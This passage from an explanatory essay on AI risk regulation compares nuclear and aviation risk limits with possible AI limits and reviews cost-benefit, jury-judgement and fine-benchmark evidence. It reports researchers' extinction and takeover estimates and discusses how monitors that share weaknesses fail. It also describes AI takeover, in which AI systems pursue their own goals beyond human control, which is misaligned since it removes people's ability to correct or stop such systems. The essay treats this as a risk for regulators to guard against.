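This works only if the harm from a lax rule is permanent. A foreign disease may be impossible to remove once it has spread among wild fish, and nobody can reverse an extinction. If the regulator could tighten the rule after two years and prevent most of the harm, U would fall as well and the advantage would mostly disappear.

The research also has to be possible under the strict rule, and it may not be if the rule stops companies from building the system. The regulator then has to be willing to loosen the rule when the evidence arrives. Australia's ban on uncooked salmon lasted 24 years and ended under threat of trade retaliation, which suggests an unnecessary precaution can be hard to remove once an industry depends on it.

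Strict rules can also do permanent harm. A patient who dies waiting for a cure gains nothing when the regulator relaxes the rule a year later. The deaths in the table above are irreversible in this sense. Extinction is worse because it also removes every later chance to correct the mistake.

### Extra weight for risks without consent

Some people think that safety should count for more than money when one person imposes a risk on another. Many US agencies deliberately overestimate risks they are unsure about. The law professor Mark Geistfeld reports in *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money* (2001) that the Environmental Protection Agency overestimated cancer risks by at least a factor of seven. The usual justification is that missing a hazard kills people, while a false alarm costs only money, so U is larger than C in the formula.

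Geistfeld tried to work out how much extra weight safety deserves. Suppose a driver could remove a risk to a pedestrian by spending $50, and the pedestrian would accept the risk for $30. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the driver skip the precaution, because $50 is more than $30. But the driver doesn't pay the pedestrian the $30, and no later payment can compensate someone who has died, so the driver keeps $30 that in fairness belongs to the pedestrian.

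Geistfeld's remedy is to make the driver spend that money on safety. If B is the cost of a precaution and W is the payment the victim would accept, the usual rule requires the precaution when B < W. Putting the unpaid compensation towards the precaution reduces its cost to B − W, so the rule becomes

B − W < W, or equivalently B < 2W

Safety now has twice its usual weight, and the driver has to take the precaution, because $50 is less than $60.

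This seems to support a stricter standard for AI, since people have not consented to the risk. But Geistfeld makes an exception for precautions that protect many people at once. If ten pedestrians would each accept $30, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires the driver to spend up to $300 on protecting them. Each pedestrian benefits from the full $300, far more than the $60 that one of them could demand alone. If they bargained as a group, they could demand up to $600. Geistfeld thinks $300 is fair because it is near the middle of this range, so the ordinary rule needs no change. A precaution against extinction protects everyone alive, so it is the clearest example of this exception.

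Another exception covers people who impose equal risks on one another, as two drivers do. Each gives up something for the other's safety and receives the same protection in return. This exception would not cover an AI company, because most of the people the company endangers do not endanger it in the same way.

Geistfeld also limits the extra weight to cases where the money would otherwise go to ordinary economic interests. If the money would have bought vaccines, both sides of the comparison involve safety, and the principle no longer favours either. Patients waiting for a treatment could therefore cite this limit to argue against a delay, but a company that would lose profits from the delay could not.

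Even where it applies, a double weight makes only a modest difference. If needless laxity was already nine times as bad as needless strictness, doubling U lowers the required probability from 10% to about 5%. That could matter in a close case, but it can't justify making one limit 100,000 times stricter than another. Geistfeld rejects the extreme view that safety should always come first. He quotes Kip Viscusi's calculation that spending the entire American national income on preventing fatal accidents would provide only $55 million for each one, and leave nothing for food, housing or medicine.

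### Judging the cases side by side

A regulator could also show people the conflicting cases side by side and ask what they think. Each judgement may have seemed sensible on its own, but the comparison might show which one people would change.

*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001, later published in the *Stanford Law Review*) tested this on 1,035 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. The participants considered punitive damages, which courts impose on top of compensation to punish a wrongdoer. The cases came in pairs, one involving physical injury and the other financial loss. In one pair, the injury case involved a child who went to hospital after a childproof cap failed, and the financial case involved a company that sold repainted cars as new. Every defendant was a company with yearly profits of about $150 million, and participants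 were told to assume that it had already paid $500,000 in compensation.

Each participant judged either an injury case or a financial case alone, then read a case of the other kind, said which of the two deserved more punishment, and judged the second case. Some participants gave amounts in dollars and others used a rating scale. The median award for an injury case, averaged over three such cases, was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly.

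The researchers found the same pattern when they asked people to support causes such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers or protecting dolphins. People gave more to a health cause when they compared it with an environmental one than when they judged it alone.

Sunstein and colleagues explain this by how people form categories. Asked separately, most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. They likewise compare a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries, and overlook how much worse injuries are than frauds. Converting outrage into dollars is also hard, because people who agree on how bad an act was may have no shared idea of what amount that implies. In earlier experiments, mock juries that heard the same case sometimes reached awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

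Government penalties show a similar pattern. Within each American agency, worse violations generally carried higher maximum fines. But across agencies, the maximum was $7,000 for a serious breach of workplace safety law and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had compared all the penalties.

Risk limits probably have the same weakness. Nuclear regulators compare their goals with other nuclear goals, and few people have a clear sense of how one in a million differs from one in 100 million. But the experiment was about punishment, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would set a tolerable accident frequency.

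It also gives limited support to levelling up. When people compared the cases, they raised the injury awards and left the financial ones unchanged, so they wanted a bigger difference between injury and fraud than their separate judgements had shown, not equal awards. People comparing AI with a nuclear reactor might likewise want a stricter limit for AI than for the reactor, as the severity argument recommends, or a looser one if they thought AI's benefits were greater.

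The choice of comparison can determine the answer. The researchers rejected simply showing jurors other cases, partly because it would be easy to pick a category that pushed awards up or down. Similarly, an AI campaigner can choose nuclear power as the comparison, and an AI company can choose driving. Using many comparisons would make this harder, but people can keep only a few in mind at once.

How someone groups the cases also matters. In 1986 an official at the US government's budget office made a table of what different regulations cost per life saved. Comparing them all as ways to save lives made the gaps look absurd. Critics replied that the risks differed in ways the table left out, such as whether people could control them. A side-by-side comparison cannot settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the cases belong in the same table.

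Sunstein and his co-authors wanted corrections in both directions. They thought judges should be able to raise awards that are too low as well as cut those that are too high. Agencies could choose fines near the top of the permitted range for workplace violations and near the bottom for violations involving wild birds. A permanent commission could look for the worst anomalies across the whole system. They doubted that people have a fully consistent set of moral views for the commission to discover, and thought it should start with the errors almost everyone would recognise.

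### Comparing with an outside benchmark

The remaining option is to judge both standards against something that does not depend on either. Viscusi's *The Fatal Failure of the Regulatory State* (2018) does this for the fines that American agencies impose after deaths. When agencies decide whether a new safety rule is worthwhile, they value each death it would prevent at about $9 million or more. But when a company broke workplace safety rules and a worker died, the median fine in the 2016 financial year was $6,500 at the federal level and $2,500 in states that run their own programmes.

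The same government therefore valued a worker's life nearly 1,400 times more highly when writing rules than when enforcing them. Even one of the largest fines, $21.4 million for a 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at a BP refinery in Texas, came to only about $1.4 million per death. At $10 million a life, it would have been $150 million. Fines were low partly because Congress capped them. In 2018 the maximum for a serious violation was $12,934, unless the company had broken the rules wilfully or repeatedly.

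Viscusi wants Congress to raise the fines to match the value of a statistical life that agencies use when they write rules. This would adopt the higher figure, but not for the reason that supporters of the strictest standard usually give. Viscusi treats the value of a statistical life as the right amount to deter companies from taking too many risks, so if fines were far above it, the same reasoning would support cutting them. Viscusi also judges the cost of safety rules by this value, so applying it to both can justify stricter penalties and looser rules at the same time.

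Comparing the fines with $9 million somewhat overstates how low they are. A company whose workers die may also face lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and demands for higher wages, which also give it reasons to be careful. If those costs came to $2 million per death, a fine of $7 million would bring the total to $9 million. But it is hard to see how these other costs could make $6,500 the right fine.

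Workplace fines are an unusually clear case because several methods give the same answer. Sunstein and his co-authors were confident that political pressure was a large part of the reason the fines were so low. Most people would probably be surprised that the fine for importing a bird could be higher than the fine for endangering a worker. The workplace fines also fall far below an outside benchmark. Tightening the limits for chemical works would require similar evidence about them, and loosening the limits for reactors would require evidence that they are too strict.

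A benchmark of this kind is harder to use for AI. The value of a statistical life is estimated from ordinary jobs and purchases in which people trade money against very small risks. At $9 million a life, it implies that people would accept a 1 in 10 chance of death for $900,000 and certain death for $9 million, but many would refuse both. The benchmark could therefore help a regulator decide how much to spend on reducing a risk that is already small, but it is unreliable for a risk as large as the 1 in 10 that some AI executives acknowledge.

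## What a nuclear-derived limit would demand of AI, and whether compliance could be shown

To turn the American nuclear guideline of one large release per million reactor-years into a limit for AI, a government would have to choose a unit to replace the reactor and decide how much rarer a disaster must be if it could kill everyone. It would also need a way to check whether developers comply.

### Choosing a unit

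The world has about 440 power reactors. If each one exactly met the guideline, the yearly chance of a large release somewhere would be 440 in a million, or about 1 in 2,300. For AI, the one-in-a-million limit could apply to each model, each developer or the whole world. The table assumes that 20 developers run 1,000 models between them and that the risks are independent.

| One in a million a year applies to | Yearly chance of a disaster somewhere |
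|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each developer | 1 in 50,000 |
| The whole world | 1 in a million |

A government could instead allow AI the same total worldwide risk as nuclear power, 1 in 2,300, and divide it up. Each developer's share would be about 1 in 45,000, and each model's about 1 in 2.3 million.

A limit per model would follow the nuclear rule most closely, but a company could evade it by spreading the same work over ten models and claiming ten allowances. Officials would also have to decide whether each copy of a model counts separately. Every copy has the same flaws, so a trick that defeats the safeguards on one will probably work on the rest, whereas reactors of the same design differ in site, staff and wear. If officials treated a million copies as a million reactors, the limit would allow about one disaster a year. A limit that covered only models on the market would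 also miss the newest ones, which developers often use internally first. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this.

If the limit applies to each developer separately, the total risk grows whenever a new company enters the field. Officials would also need a rule for deciding which company caused a disaster. Koessler and colleagues mention the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. Suppose a terrorist plans an attack with one company's model but could have used a competitor's instead. Removing either model alone would not have prevented the attack, so under this test neither company caused it.

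A worldwide limit avoids these problems. It also covers everyone at risk, since AI could do harm anywhere, whereas a reactor mainly endangers people nearby. But someone would have to divide the total allowed risk among countries and companies. Nobody does this even for nuclear power, where each country licenses its own reactors and the world's total risk rises whenever a new one opens.

### Extending the figure to extinction

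The guideline gives no number of deaths, so extending it to extinction requires an assumption. Suppose it covers accidents that kill 1,000 people. This is about the number of later cancer deaths in the calculations for the Limerick plant. Extinction would kill eight billion people, or 8 million times as many. The limit for an accident that kills N people is then

F = 10⁻⁶ × (1,000/N)ˢ

where s is 1 for an F-N line with a slope of −1, and 2 for a line with a slope of −2. For eight billion deaths, this gives:

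- Slope −1: 10⁻⁶ ÷ 8,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹³, or 1.25 in 10 trillion a year
- Slope −2: 10⁻⁶ ÷ 8,000,000² = 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰, or 1.6 in 100 billion billion a year

Under the steeper line, the average wait for an extinction would be more than four billion times the age of the universe. Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year is far looser than either result.

Part of the gap arises because Russell's limit covers all the AI in the world, while these calculations start from a single reactor. The next table adds a version that starts from all 440 reactors.

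| Starting point, for 1,000 deaths | Extinction limit, slope −1 | Extinction limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor (1 in a million a year) | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 64 billion billion |
| All reactors (1 in 2,300 a year) | 1 in 18 billion | 1 in 145 million billion |

Russell's limit is only 18 to 180 times looser than the most lenient figure in this table. The table's own figures differ by a factor of about 3.5 billion, even though they all come from the same guideline. If the guideline covered accidents that kill 100 people, which is closer to how ONR treats it, the limits would be 10 times lower with a slope of −1 and 100 times lower with a slope of −2.

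Nuclear practice therefore does not determine a limit for extinction risk. Regulators drew F-N lines for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people, and none has chosen a slope for billions. Some of the results are also hard to take seriously as policy. A limit of 1 in 8 trillion a year would require AI to be 80,000 times less likely to end humanity than an asteroid is, using Russell's figure for asteroids. The comparison with asteroids justifies Russell's own limit better than the comparison with meltdowns does.

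Supporters of strict limits can still derive a ceiling from nuclear practice. If society tolerated the same annual probability of extinction as it does of a large radioactive release somewhere in the world, giving no weight to the billions of extra deaths, the limit would be 1 in 2,300 a year. Anyone who wants a looser limit needs an argument about AI's benefits, such as Bostrom's.

### What researchers estimated in 2026

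Several AI researchers think the danger is far above even that ceiling. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. He worries about later systems that improve themselves, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

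Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In an interview the following week, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

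Klainerman's note *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down.

| Researcher | Estimate | Average chance per year |
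|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction, above 10% within a decade | Above 1 in 95 |
| Christiano | Takeover, about 10% within a year | About 1 in 10 |
| Williams (reportedly) | Extinction, 70% within three years without regulation or a slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| Irving | Extinction, about 50%, no period given | Unknown |

Hubinger's estimate is about a million times Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million, and more than 20 times the ceiling of 1 in 2,300. If he is even roughly right, AI fails every version of the nuclear limit, regardless of the unit and slope chosen.

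Christiano's figure is harder to compare because he was talking about a takeover. In the lecture, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, he defined this as AI systems pursuing their own goals and being in control, with people as powerless to stop them as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but some or all could survive. An F-N line counts only deaths, so it would put no limit on a permanent takeover that killed nobody. A regulator who wanted to prevent such a takeover would have to treat loss of control as a harm in itself.

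None of these numbers comes from a record of past events. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data supports. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. In the 2023 survey that the ExxonMobil engineer used, the question with a median answer of 5% had a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people arriving at a talk on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

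Even if Hubinger's estimate is 20 times too high, the risk is still slightly above 1 in 2,300 a year. For AI to meet Russell's limit already, the estimate would have to be a million times too high. That is possible, since many people consider the whole scenario far-fetched, but nobody has measurements that show it.

### Why testing cannot show that a failure is rare enough

Engineers met the same problem when aircraft makers began to put software in charge of flight controls, which were subject to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not show that software met such a limit.

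A program that fails once in a billion hours runs for 114,000 years, on average, before it fails. To be 95% confident that a program's failure rate is that low, testers need to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years.

Butler and Finelli also looked at ways around this, such as having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions check one another. If each of two versions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But to confirm that failures this rare are independent, testers would have to run the programs for about as many hours as they hoped to avoid. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already cast doubt on independence. They had students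 write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident someone should be in a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the person has no other evidence, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

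t₀/(t₀ + t)

A billion hours without a failure therefore gives only an even chance of another billion without one. A year without a failure, or 8,760 hours, gives about a 1 in 114,000 chance of running a further billion hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but falls far short of establishing a failure rate of one per billion hours. After a test of realistic length, someone can believe in that rate only if they were nearly sure of it before the test started.

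AI is a harder case than flight software. These calculations assume that the program stays the same and that the tests resemble real use. AI developers replace their models every few months, which restarts the count. Ziosi and colleagues add that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will, and that small changes in wording can change the results. For a worldwide limit of 1 in 100 million a year, 95% confidence would take 300 million years without a disaster, and a failed test could be an extinction. Running more copies would not shorten the time needed, because they would all share one world.

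A mathematical proof could in principle replace testing, since it can cover every input to a program. But a proof shows that a program matches a specification, and nobody knows how to write a specification for "does not help cause a catastrophe".

Another option is to divide a disaster into steps that are common enough to test. Koessler and colleagues split a biological attack into five: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. If an attacker has a 1 in 40 chance at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 1 in 100 million. Testers can check a 1 in 40 chance with about 120 trials. But attackers who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. If 1 in 10,000 attackers is good enough to complete every step, the true chance is at least 1 in 10,000, and 120 trials of each step would almost certainly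 miss such attackers.

The OECD's account of the AI Action Summit discusses nuclear and aviation figures under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants were wary of the analogy because AI is new, changes constantly and has too many uses, and these reasons would apply even to a lax limit. The results from 1993 concern the size of the number, and would hold even for a simple, unchanging program with a single use. Participants also warned against applying one standard to every kind of AI risk, because the evidence varies. Cybercrime, for example, has a long record, while AI systems acting on their own have hardly any.

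### An unstated ban, or a reason to stop

Some people conclude that a regulator should not set a limit that nobody can show they meet. If officials insist on proof, they ban the technology without saying so or holding a public debate about what would be lost. If they accept estimates, companies have an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

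In the five-step calculation, a 1 in 10 chance at each step means that an attack succeeds 1 time in 100,000. A company that needs 1 in 100 million only has to persuade its experts to say 1 in 40 at each step instead. Any one of those changes would be hard to prove wrong, but together they make the estimate about a thousand times lower. Koessler and her co-authors suggest giving each step to a separate assessor who does not see the whole calculation. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but it does not help if the steps are linked in a way that nobody has noticed.

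Others, including Russell, draw the opposite conclusion, that a developer who cannot show that a system is safe should not build it. On this view, the public should not have to bear a risk because the developer finds it hard to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that preventing extinction would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate a halt. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

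Both sides can accept that a limit of 1 in 100 million, strictly enforced, would be a ban, but they disagree about whether a ban is justified. A government that wants a ban would do better to propose it openly, because it would then have to state which systems the ban covers and what would end it.

Requiring proof of safety before granting permission is too strict as a general rule. Nobody could have shown in advance that electricity grids or the internet had less than a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of ending humanity. The requirement makes sense only where there is a credible reason to suspect a catastrophe. The researchers' estimates provide such a reason for superintelligence, but not for a program that reads mammograms.

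Those estimates are also more useful for showing that a system fails a limit than for showing that it passes. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in a billion. But if well-informed people at the companies think the danger is around 1 in 100 a year, a regulator can conclude without precise measurements that the developers have not shown it to be a million times lower. A supporter of strict limits can therefore admit that the numbers are rough and still use them. The argument is weakest in its assumption that the people giving the estimates are well informed about something that has never happened.

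Requiring strict proof would also go further than nuclear regulation does. Özcan includes the large-release figure in what American operators must demonstrate, but the NRC never made it a condition for a licence. Someone could still argue for a tougher rule for AI because people can recover from a reactor accident but not from extinction. They could not, however, present that rule as treating AI like nuclear power.

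Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, a condition that developers could meet (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing this might take six to twelve months. He argues that a company that slowed down for safety would gain little if a rival could steal its work and race ahead. Inspectors could check compliance by hiring people to attempt a break-in. Meeting the condition would not show that the risk of extinction was below any particular number, and Christiano admits that few people share his view.

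### Borrowing practices instead of the number

Aviation regulators faced the same problem and stopped asking manufacturers to state a failure rate for software. DO-178, the industry's standard for aircraft software, treats no method of estimating that rate as reliable. It grades each program by how bad its failure would be. At the highest grade, manufacturers have to trace every requirement through to the code, test the code far more thoroughly than at lower grades, and have independent people check much of the work. The figure of one in a billion still applies to parts that wear out or break at random, for which engineers have data.

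AI regulators could copy this approach, starting with the burden of proof. In the four industries that Özcan compared with AI, companies have to show a government agency that their products are safe enough, and inspectors return later to check. Regulators could place the same burden on AI developers without setting a figure like 1 in 100 million. They could, for instance, require a developer to show that hired experts tried for a set number of hours to get useful weapons advice from a model and failed. The developer of a superintelligent system might have no convincing evidence to show, and the requirement would then in practice be a ban.

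Developers could present this evidence in a safety case, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether the method suits AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies whose hazards they largely understood. A safety case cannot rule out a danger nobody has thought of, so even a well-written one might give false comfort about the kind of failure that matters most.

Independent review would help to catch weak arguments and convenient estimates, provided that it really was independent. As Ziosi and her co-authors describe, the developer often chooses and pays the outside assessor, decides what the assessor may examine, and can sometimes block publication of bad results. They list several proposed remedies:

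- a regulator could keep a list of approved assessors and rotate them between companies;
- developers could pay into a common fund instead of hiring assessors directly;
- assessors could have a legal right to publish critical findings.

Access is a further difficulty. Assessors who can only send questions to a model and read its answers tend to miss risks, but letting them examine its inner workings creates another opportunity for theft. A company can also refuse access altogether where review is voluntary, whereas a nuclear operator cannot turn away its own regulator's inspectors. Maxwell reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security organisations outside the United States, including the British government's AI Security Institute.

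Reviewers would also need information that companies do not have. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about which groups want to use the models for an attack and how well prepared the targets are. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a regulator might have to make its own estimates of risk.

Layered safeguards are the third practice AI developers could take from nuclear plants. Safety engineers rank safeguards by how likely they are to keep working. Designs that remove the hazard come first, then barriers and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, a developer could leave the most dangerous material out of its training data, add a filter that blocks harmful answers, and forbid such uses in the terms of service. Only the first would still help if a thief copied the model and removed the filter.

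Layers protect much less if they share a weakness, as the 27 student programs did. If a company uses one AI model to monitor another and trained both on similar data by similar methods, the two will probably miss some of the same problems. Mixing different kinds of layers makes a shared weakness less likely. Koessler and her co-authors mention dividing decisions among several people, designing systems to fail harmlessly, and keeping components separate enough that one failure does not spread to the rest.

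Risk estimates could still have a role. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose estimate exceeds the chosen risk tolerance could be required to notify its board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto a release, or to commission further tests from outsiders. A bad estimate would then do less damage than if the decision depended on it alone. They also recommend collecting data on near misses and small accidents, which would gradually improve the estimates. Near misses can teach some of the lessons that aviation learned from crashes, with less harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so a duty to report would be an obvious improvement.

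The main objection to borrowing only the practices is that nobody can say when a developer has done enough. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is about 1 in 100, and good practices make it ten times smaller. The remaining 1 in 1,000 chance would be more than twice the ceiling of 1 in 2,300, and someone who trusts Hubinger's estimate would still have good reason to oppose building the system. If the danger is closer to 1 in 10 million, the same practices would cost money and cause some delay, but far less than a ban would.
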